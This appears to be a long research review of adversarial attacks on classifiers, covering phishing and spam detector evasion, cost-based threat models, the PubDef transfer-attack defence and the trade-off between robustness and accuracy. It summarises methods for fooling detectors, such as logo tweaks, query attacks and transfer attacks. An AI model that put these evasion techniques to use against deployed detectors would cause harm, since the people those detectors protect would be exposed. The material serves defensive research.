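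They then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes its developers couldn't have predicted. They looked more closely at a small subset of the remaining pages and found simple tricks that phishers had used for decades.

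PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which draws on the public attack catalogue MITRE ATLAS, describes attackers making simple manual changes to phishing pages, mostly to company logos. The changes fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with well-known brands. Other parts of the system still identified the pages as phishing, so fooling one model wasn't enough for the attack to succeed.

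Other researchers have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes over 9,000 phishing sites that "evaded" the detector, and cites them as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques. That overstates the case, since the detector was only unsure about these pages and most of them were unfamiliar to it rather than altered to fool it. But the paper is right to count the smaller group of altered pages as adversarial examples, however the attackers found the alterations. The two papers mainly disagree about how much a lack of gradients matters.

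The second case study was Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The upper layers block attacks on a large scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. All the layers mix machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. Spammers must get past every layer. The response they see is delayed and combines several layers' results, so they may not know which part stopped them, or even that a model was involved. An attack on the final model alone, with unlimited queries and immediate scores, would be a poor measure of this system's performance.

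Facebook's spammers may use simple methods without being amateurs. *Facebook Immune System*, an earlier Facebook paper by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers who are well funded, employ skilled people full time and control worldwide networks of infected computers. If such attackers choose simple methods, it is probably because those methods are profitable, and they could afford better ones if they had to.

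The third case, a contest in August and September 2021, shows what people with relevant skills can do without a model's weights. According to the organiser's report, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), nine participants tried to get 10 phishing pages past 7 models without changing how the pages looked. Each success earned a point, and the organisers broke ties by query count. Four teams scored the maximum of 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Submitting a complete set of answers took 70 queries.

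Apruzzese and colleagues found that the first- and third-place teams, which made 320 and 608 queries, relied only on their expertise in the field. The organisers' own testers needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about how the system worked. The comparison isn't quite fair, because contestants had a reason to limit their queries and the testers may not have. But it suggests that knowing about web pages can help an attacker more than knowing about the model. Queries alone achieved little, since the last-place team made 110,222 and scored 3 points.

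The contest also showed that the number of queries is a bad measure of effort. Among the top four teams, the winner submitted its solution last and the third-placed team submitted first. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the 608-query method. The contest shows that attackers can beat a detector without gradients, but it doesn't show how criminals behave, because the contestants were volunteers playing by published rules and the winners came from the security company Kaspersky.

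### Threat models with a system and a price

To see whether researchers were studying such attackers, Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from the four leading computer-security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as work on attacks against machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave any cost in money, and those covered only expenses. None counted the human work involved. Attack papers generally measured the number of queries instead, and defence papers measured lost performance.

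They said that each paper's findings were still valuable, and blamed part of the gap on companies, which rarely let outsiders study their systems. But they objected that someone who read all 88 papers would learn a lot about how to fool a neural network and very little about whether doing so was worth the effort.

One position is that a threat model should describe an attack on the whole system, not just the model inside it. A spammer wants people to see an advertisement, and fooling one classifier doesn't help if another layer deletes the message. The threat model should also cover what an outsider can learn about the system, including whether they can see any response. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found that adversarial examples were not the only method open to attackers, and that it was unclear how the usual threat model applied to deployed systems.

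The second position is that threat models should include costs. Attackers won't bother with an attack that costs more than it is worth, and developers won't build a defence against one that is unlikely to happen. A defence can therefore succeed by making an attack unprofitable, even if the attack remains possible. The cost has to include people's time. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal business is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious common feature for defenders to spot, rather than the optimisation behind an adversarial example.

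Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This contradicts Carlini and colleagues, who saw no justification for studying attackers unaware of the defence. But that was a judgement about research, not about how a company can reduce its losses.

Some researchers on network intrusion detection, which looks for signs of an attack in computer traffic, make this argument too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers can't obtain such a detector's gradients and that its owners don't design it for outsiders to query. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this field. However, its account of what attackers do relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so the paper shows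 that the view is still current but adds little evidence for it.

### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should use the most accurate ordinary model they can build and control attacks by other means. Robust models are less accurate and can take hundreds of times as much computation to train. By their cost formula, a typical company would lose more from these drawbacks than it would save from robustness, unless attacks were frequent or especially costly.

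In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Raff and colleagues rated white-box attacks on an average company as impractical, but considered black-box attacks realistic when the aim was to fool a deployed model. They reasoned that anyone who has gained full access to a company's models can probably do harm more easily in another way. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the patient's record instead. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements of how often attacks occur.

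In one experiment, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. That gap won't hold everywhere, because most of the attack pages that Zhang and colleagues took from one web agent also worked on others.

The alternatives that Raff and colleagues recommend mostly concern access and procedure:

- Make people sign up with a credit card or a security key before they can use the model, so that each attempt carries more cost or risk.
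- Add hand-written rules to the model's decisions, chosen so that an attacker can't easily get round them.
- Retrain the model regularly, so that an attack stops working before it has paid for itself.
- Check a random sample of predictions carefully by hand. This also gives the company an estimate of how often people attack it.

Retraining is probably the weakest of these, because a new model tends to have the same faults as the old one. Checking by hand seems more useful because it replaces a guess about attackers with data, though the checkers must be able to recognise a successful attack.

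Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight incidents and published attacks that people had described as real-world cases. In one, fraudsters got past a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office and stole $77 million. Raff's team proposed registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have made the accuracy of the face-recognition model much less important. In another, researchers found a way past the antivirus product Cylance. Raff's team thought a robust model was one of the few workable options in that case, because anyone could install the product at home and study it.

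They concluded that robust models helped most after a theft of data or code, and when a company ships its model to users who can take it apart. In both cases, an attacker can come close to white-box knowledge. Their position is therefore closer to that of Carlini and colleagues than their title suggests, since they too would prepare for a white-box attacker when an attacker could plausibly get the model. They also advise governments, banks and suppliers of models to other companies to take robustness seriously, because these organisations have determined enemies or offer attackers large rewards.

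### When the cheapest route closes

The main weakness of this view follows from its own assumption that attackers choose the easiest method that works. If they do, their current methods reflect current defences more than attackers' abilities. Phishers use decades-old tricks because the tricks still work. Once a company blocks those tricks, some phishers will give up, but others will switch to the next easiest method, which the company may have left out of its threat model as unrealistic.

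Raff and colleagues write that if a company improves only its ordinary security and its models' accuracy, adversarial attacks will "eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". They therefore want every company to at least include robustness in its long-term plan. Attacks can also become less expensive without any change in the defence. Raff and colleagues ask how dangerous attacks might become if attackers automated the search for weaknesses. The cost of an attack currently protects many systems, and much of that cost is skilled labour, so a threat model based on today's costs could quickly become too optimistic.

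A company can reply that it will revise its threat model as attackers change. This is reasonable for spam, because one unwanted message does little harm and the filter can learn from it. It is a much worse plan when the first successful attack could kill someone, or when the company can't easily replace a model it has already shipped. In those cases the designer has to think about what attackers could do next, and records of past attacks help only a little.

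### Attacks that nobody sees

The attacks most likely to be missing from the evidence that attackers don't use gradients are the most successful ones, and more searching of the same kind wouldn't find them. The AI Incident Database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported. The phishing sample consisted of pages that the detector was unsure about. If a page had fooled the detector completely, the detector would have confidently labelled it harmless, and the experts would probably never have seen it. Even when investigators have the altered input, they may not be able to tell whether its maker used gradients, trial and error or luck.

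Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call the task of proving it a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for something that is impossible to prove, and support research into forensic methods for adversarial examples. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that they were unable to identify an attacker who computes gradients, which summarises their finding more accurately than their own title does.

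The absence of gradients may also matter less than the title implies, because attackers can search for damaging changes without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries changes at random and keeps whichever works best. This is less efficient than using a gradient, but it finds the same weaknesses. The attacker doesn't need the weights to do this, and can learn a good deal about the defence from what gets through. The case studies are therefore reasonable evidence against assuming that every attacker has the weights, but much weaker evidence that attackers don't know a defence is there.

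## The case for defending against a limited attacker and restricting the rest

Some researchers agree that few attackers have a model's weights, but still want the model itself to resist attack. They would use ordinary security controls against the attacks those controls can stop, and train the model only against the rest. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea in detail for image classifiers.

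A company can prevent white-box attacks by keeping its weights secret, as long as they stay secret. It can make query attacks harder by limiting how many inputs each user submits, returning only labels and watching for suspicious series of queries. None of these measures stops a transfer attack, which needs only a public model and a single submission. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore trained their own model, also called PubDef, to resist this one type of attack. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) takes the same approach.

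In a set of slides, Sitawarin and colleagues call the arrangement a "Swiss cheese" model, a term from accident prevention for layers of protection that cover each other's holes. The term overstates the protection here because each of their layers deals with a different attack, so if one fails, the others may not stop the attack it was meant to block.

### What the attacker can and can't do

The attacker wants any wrong label and can make only a small change to each pixel. Sitawarin and colleagues add three assumptions about knowledge and access:

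1. The attacker has every public model built for the same task, including its weights. Anyone can download such models from online collections, so attacks that use them are cheap and take little skill.
2. The attacker can't train or fine-tune a model. Suitable training data may not be public, or training may cost more than the attack is worth.
3. The attacker can submit one or more altered inputs but can't run a query attack. This suits login checks and malware detectors, where a single failure exposes the attacker, and services that already have a working defence against mass querying.

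Within these limits, the attacker knows the defender's strategy and always chooses the public model and attack algorithm that do the most damage. This partly meets Carlini and colleagues' demand that the attacker should know how the defence works. But the most obvious way to use that knowledge would be to train a copy of the defended model, which the second assumption rules out.

That assumption is probably the weakest of the three. Fenaux and colleagues say that training data typically comes from public sources, and that attackers typically train their surrogates on the same data as the target. PubDef's tests use public datasets, and its code is also public. The assumption is easier to believe for a company that trains on private records. Such a company may find few public models for its task, which would make transfer attacks harder but also leave the company with fewer models to train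 against.

### From a game to a single model

An attacker who can choose among $s$ surrogates and $a$ attack algorithms has $s \times a$ possible attacks. Because this number is finite, Sitawarin and colleagues could treat attack and defense as a game and record every outcome in a payoff matrix.

In their example, the attacker has four surrogates and one algorithm, a standard attack that follows the gradient in several steps. The defender has four models, each trained to resist attacks from one surrogate. Each entry in the matrix is the accuracy of one defended model against attacks from one surrogate. Each model does best against the surrogate it trained on. If the defender always used the same model, the attacker could pick the surrogate that model handled worst, so the defender should choose a model at random, with set odds for each. A theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that both sides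 have a best set of odds. When both use them, the defender gets 73.0% of the attacked images right on average.

Sitawarin and colleagues then trained one model against all four surrogates at once, by minimising

$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x,y}\Bigl[\,L(f_\theta(x),\,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{sa}\pi_i\,L(f_\theta(x_i),\,y)\Bigr]$$

$f_\theta$ is the model, $L$ is the loss as before, and $x_i$ is the image $x$ after attack $i$. The weight $\pi_i$ on each attack was the same for all four. The first term rewards accuracy on ordinary images, and the second rewards accuracy on attacked ones.

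This model got between 90.4% and 96.3% of images right, depending on the surrogate, so even its worst result was 17 points above the value of the game. It did better because it could learn to resist all four attacks instead of guessing which one to expect. It may not be the best possible model, because there is no known efficient way to find the best strategy for both sides once the defender can choose any weights. Sitawarin and colleagues tried several rules for setting $\pi_i$ and found that picking one attack at random for each training step usually worked about as well as the more elaborate rules.

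A developer could train against every public model, but this takes a lot of computation. Sitawarin and colleagues looked for a small set that would do nearly as well, and found that the way a surrogate had been trained mattered most. They sorted public models into four types:

- models with ordinary training
- models with adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel
- models with adversarial training that limits the total change across the image
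- models trained to cope with corrupted images, such as blurred ones

They used one surrogate of each type, starting with any ordinary model for the first type and the most robust public model for each of the three robust types. They then swapped in another model of the same type if it produced more damaging attacks. They had to leave out the third type on two of their three datasets because such public models were hard to find.

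PubDef's robustness depends heavily on which types of surrogate model it uses in training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under attack fell from 88.6% to 56.9% without the corruption-trained surrogate, and to 60.1% without the one whose training limited the total change. Leaving out either of the others lowered it by 5 to 8 points. Training on all 24 public models added only about one point of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Picking surrogates at random, without making sure that every type was present, gave an average accuracy under attack of 62.9%, worse than ordinary adversarial training. A developer who overlooks a whole type of public model could therefore end up with a much weaker defence than the published figures suggest.

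*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred poorly between robust and non-robust models even when both had the same architecture, which supports grouping surrogate models by how they were trained.

### Why fixed attacks are easier to train against

A developer who uses adversarial training has to recompute the attacks whenever the model's weights change. PubDef trains against attacks that depend only on public models, whose weights stay the same, so a developer can build all the attacked images in advance and treat them as extra labelled examples.

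This also makes training faster. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that training this way for 50 passes through the data takes about as much computation as 26 passes of adversarial training. Building the attacks accounts for 16 of those 26 passes' worth of computation, and the developer can reuse the attacks for later models.

The model also has less to learn than in a white-box defence, which has to protect every point within the perturbation budget. Sitawarin and colleagues considered 264 transfer attacks, so the changes to any one picture span at most 264 directions, whereas even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values an attacker could alter. Many of the attacks are also alike. On a scale where 1 means that two changes point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated, attacks from adversarially trained surrogates of the same type averaged 0.23 or 0.24. But attacks from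 ordinary surrogates averaged only 0.04, and PubDef resisted those too, so similar directions can't be the whole explanation.

Fixed attacks also guard against the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues found in an ImageNet classifier trained against its own one-step attack. Training can distort a model's own gradient, but it can't weaken an attack already built from another model's weights.

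### Accuracy with and without an attack

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues collected 24 public models, half with ordinary training and half with some form of robust training. Pairing each model with each of 11 attack algorithms gave the 264 attacks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, while ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under the most damaging attack.

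| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

TRS was one of the leading defences against transfer attacks at the time. It combines several different models in the hope that an attack that fools one will fail on another. The adversarially trained models were the most robust ones with PubDef's architecture in a 2023 public ranking, so the comparison reflects the defences available then.

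The ImageNet figure of 63.0% comes from the paper's main results table, but the text gives 62.3%. A later comparison in the paper shows that the figures belong to two versions of PubDef. The version that weighted every surrogate equally scored 62.3%, and the one that gave more weight to the surrogates causing the highest loss scored 63.0%.

PubDef lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet, compared with 11.0 and 17.4 for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, PubDef lost 5.3 points, and the best attack still fooled the model about half the time. The test also favoured PubDef by including only the attacks it was built for, whereas adversarial training is meant to resist any small change.

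PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks, yet the others lowered accuracy only slightly more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the worst of all 264. The corresponding figures were 52.6% and 50.8% on CIFAR-100, and 70.6% and 63.0% on ImageNet. These results are encouraging, but on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the developers chose their final surrogates after comparing attacks from all the public models, so the models left out of training still influenced the design.

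Attackers can also build one attack on several surrogates at once. When Sitawarin and colleagues tested three groups of surrogates, the best attack left accuracy at 91.7%, doing less damage than the best attack from a single surrogate. They left more sophisticated combinations for later work, and researchers have since developed some. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025), for example, aims to let attackers draw on many surrogates without using more resources.

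### When the other controls fail

Sitawarin and colleagues also tested PubDef outside its threat model, and a white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training had therefore protected the model only against changes that attackers can find using public models, and other small changes to an image could still fool it. The researchers say PubDef is suitable only if its owner can keep the weights secret, which rules out software that users install on their own devices.

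PubDef was weak against query attacks too. An attacker with 1,000 queries and access to the model's scores cut PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, PubDef's accuracy fell to 0.3%, slightly below the 1.8% of a model with no defence.

The researchers then added an existing control that puts random noise into each input so that an attacker learns less from the model's answers. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy after 1,000 queries.

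| Model | No noise | Some noise | Twice as much noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% / 0.2% | 92.0% / 53.2% | 89.2% / 66.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% / 67.3% | 85.2% / 76.5% | 85.0% / 78.9% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 8.8% | 92.6% / 75.6% | 88.9% / 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef was about as robust to queries as adversarial training with noise, but it lost most of its advantage in clean accuracy. That advantage was 10.8 points without noise and 3.9 points with the larger amount of noise. Sitawarin and colleagues describe PubDef's robustness as "(almost) free", which is true of the model alone on two of the three datasets, but not of the whole system if it relies on noise to stop queries. A cap on the number of queries would not reduce clean accuracy, but it would have to work against attackers who try to get around it.

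The strategy therefore depends on the other controls much more than adversarial training does. A model defended with PubDef loses all its protection if the weights leak, while an adversarially trained model keeps some.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues had tried a similar approach in 2017, called ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model partly on attacks against itself and partly on attacks already built on other models. They saw this as a practical way to resist black-box attackers at a time when nobody had made white-box defences work on ImageNet.

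The first results looked much like PubDef's. The best of their ImageNet classifiers got 79.8% of ordinary images right, 0.6 percentage points less than the same classifier without a defence. Under the worst of 20 transfer attacks from models not used in its training, it got 73.0% right, against 55.6% for the undefended classifier. It also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition between attacks and defences.

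Tramèr and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this success to last. A model that resists the attacks it trained on has a limit on its error against future attacks, provided those attacks aren't "much stronger" on average. But other researchers soon found better ways to build transfer attacks. In a note added to the paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the best of these attacks had reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy with a nearly identical perturbation budget. They also said that adversarial training with multi-step attacks had overtaken their method, even as a defense against black-box attackers.

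The general approach had failed once before because attack algorithms improved, even though the attacker's access stayed the same. PubDef's designers had learned from some of this. They trained against a multi-step attack, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used a one-step attack, and they included robustly trained surrogates. Their 11 test algorithms cover several of the techniques that had weakened the earlier defence, but not the particular attack that brought it down to 22%.

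They were also right to report accuracy under the worst attack. The winning defense in the 2017 competition averaged 95.3% accuracy over all submitted attacks, but only 11.8% against the worst one.

### Surrogates that resemble the target

Newer work suggests that the choice of surrogate matters at least as much as the attack algorithm. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers and found that attackers usually did best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. With no attack, the defended classifiers got 12.3% of CIFAR-10 images wrong. The best attack from an undefended surrogate raised that error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. Earlier tests of transfer attacks had used only undefended surrogates, which made defences look better than they were.

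PubDef avoids that mistake, since half of the 24 surrogates in its tests had robust training, but none of them was a PubDef model. An attacker who knew the method could train one and build attacks on it. Mądry and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that attacks built on a surrogate with the same defence as the target can do much more damage than attacks built on an ordinary one. The gap might be smaller for PubDef, but until someone tests it, 88.6% is best read as PubDef's accuracy against attackers who use other people's models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds to the concern by arguing that defences with similar training share weak areas and that a breach of one exposes the rest.

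The danger could also grow if the method became popular. Under PubDef's threat model, the attacker has access to every public model for the task, including any PubDef model whose owner released it. Developers would then have to train against the new release as well.

Hiding whether a model has a defence doesn't seem to help much. In one version of a game studied by Fenaux and colleagues, the attacker has to guess whether the target is defended; in the other, the defender reveals it first. Revealing it raised the error rate in 11 of 18 comparisons, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the difference was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. The researchers take this as a sign that openness can harm security, but the effect is small enough for the owner of a single classifier to ignore. The game covers only whether a defence exists,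 so it doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from knowing which defence it is.

*MAPE* (2026) describes a separate model that defends classifiers against transfer attacks. A developer can add it to different classifiers without retraining it for each one, and it has little effect on clean accuracy. In tests on unfamiliar attacks, it did better than two other defences that also work separately from the classifier, including HGD, the denoiser that Athalye and Carlini had broken. The comparison didn't include PubDef, and no independent group appears to have published an adaptive attack on PubDef, so the evidence for it still comes mainly from its designers' own tests.

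## What robustness to a fully informed attacker costs and what it buys

PubDef is attractive because it loses much less clean accuracy than adversarial training does, 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 compared with 11.0. How much that advantage matters depends on whether the loss from adversarial training is permanent, how large it is for the best models, and what the developer gets in return. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether the loss is permanent.

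### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature $x_1$ and $d$ weak features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

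The strong feature is usually right. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution whose mean is shifted only slightly towards the correct label, because $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature is only slightly better than chance, but the average of many is very reliable. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. If $p$ is 0.95, the strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for high accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

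Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, whose values are $+1$ and $-1$. But the attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the weak features look just as they would for the opposite label. Under this attack, a classifier that uses only the average of the weak features gets 0.13% of inputs right.

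Tsipras and colleagues proved that this affects every accurate classifier. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

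The limit of 19% comes from the inputs on which the two kinds of feature disagree. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature points to the wrong label and the weak ones to the right label. A classifier that is wrong on only 1% of all inputs can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of that 5%. The attack creates the same kind of disagreement in 95% of inputs, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. In the remaining 5%, every feature points to the wrong label after the attack, so these inputs can't raise the limit.

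### Why secrecy would not help in this task

The attacker in the proof subtracts $2\eta y$ from each weak feature. This requires the correct label and some knowledge of how the features vary with it, but not the weights, the architecture, any queries or a surrogate model. The same altered inputs defeat every accurate classifier for the task. The 19% limit therefore applies equally to a white-box attacker and to someone who has only studied the data, so hiding the model wouldn't help its owner.

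In this task, the developer loses accuracy because of what the attacker can change, so assuming the attacker has less access to the weights wouldn't recover any of that accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may help explain why attacks transfer between real models.

Accurate classifiers of real images don't seem to depend entirely on the same fragile features. PubDef classified 96.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 88.6% under the worst of 264 transfer attacks. If every accurate classifier relied on the same fragile features, good transfer attacks should have lowered PubDef's accuracy more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because those attacks may have missed the changes that would fool any accurate model. But it suggests that part of the loss in clean accuracy on real images comes from defending against an attacker who can search for one particular model's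 weaknesses.

### Whether real images leave room for both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict isn't inherent in real image data. Their argument starts from the distance between classes. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that an attacker can move an input by less than $r$. The altered input is then less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class,

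$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\bigl(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\bigr),$$

where $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ contains every possible input of class $i$, will get both the original and the altered input right.

Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The datasets included MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

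| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Except for a few duplicated or very noisy images, images from different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. But in the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes overlap because a normally distributed feature can take any value. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

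The measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a dataset drawn from the constructed task would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 samples, any two samples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the perturbation budget of 0.06. Samples with thousands of features are nearly always far apart by this measure, even when the distributions they come from overlap.

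Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their theorem covers all possible inputs, but they measured only the images in the datasets, so they don't claim to have shown that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on new data. They built networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the datasets to show that such networks exist, not to propose a training method.

Their training experiments are more persuasive. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of CIFAR-10's ordinary training images and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but much of this didn't carry over to new images.

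One standard remedy is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. On SVHN, dropout raised the most robust method's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10. It raised the clean accuracy of ordinary adversarial training from 83.5% to 85.2%, still below the 93.8% of an undefended network, and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%.

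### The explanation from limited data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also expected the conflict to disappear with enough data. Researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice, so people are classifiers that the perturbations don't affect. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use fragile features that people ignore.

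It is still puzzling that adversarial training hurts, since the altered images it adds have correct labels. Raghunathan and colleagues used a linear model with three weights to show how correct extra data can make a model worse. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, \theta_3)$ and the only training example is the input $(0,0,1)$. This example determines the third weight but not the other two. The training method picks the smallest set of weights that fits the data, so it sets the first two to 0. This makes the first weight wrong by 1 and the second correct.

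Now add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct answer, which is 1. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The error in the first weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average squares of the first two features across ordinary inputs, and the features are uncorrelated, the average squared error changes from

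$$\lambda_1 \quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2),$$

so the extra example does harm whenever $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. The example corrects the model in one direction, but the model has too little data to avoid a new mistake in another. More data would fix both weights, and the problem would go away.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a roughly opposite trend, mainly on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were scarce and reduced it once they were plentiful. Both trends come from fairly small datasets, so neither reliably predicts what would happen with unlimited data.

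If the problem is too little data, unlabelled images could help. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of new images, and the developer uses them to train a robust model. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that this removed most of the trade-off in an artificial problem. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it removes the trade-off completely in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images, and helped most when there were few.

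The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the loss of accuracy is permanent. The constructed task proves that robustness and accuracy can conflict, but the experiments on overfitting suggest that much of the present loss comes from limited data and imperfect training. A developer choosing a model now still needs to know how large the loss is.

### How large the gap is

The cost depends on how large a change the model has to withstand. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture for several perturbation budgets:

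| Largest change to each pixel value | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy with adversarial training | Robust accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training a model to withstand the smallest change lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 points, and training for the usual budget of 8/255 lowered it by 12.6. On handwritten digits, adversarial training for a small budget did not lower this accuracy.

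*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made a much wider comparison, covering all 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Developers of robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* added that figure by comparing each robust model with several ordinary ones: the best and the median on the results site Papers with Code, the best available when the robust model came out, and one with the same or a similar architecture.

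The table shows how many percentage points, on average, the robust models' clean accuracy fell below three of these baselines. The last column leaves out cases where Bunzel used a similar architecture because he could find no published figure for the same one. In the second row, the attacker faces a limit on the total change across the image instead of on the change to each pixel.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Below the best ordinary model | Below the median ordinary model | Below the same architecture |
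|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 |
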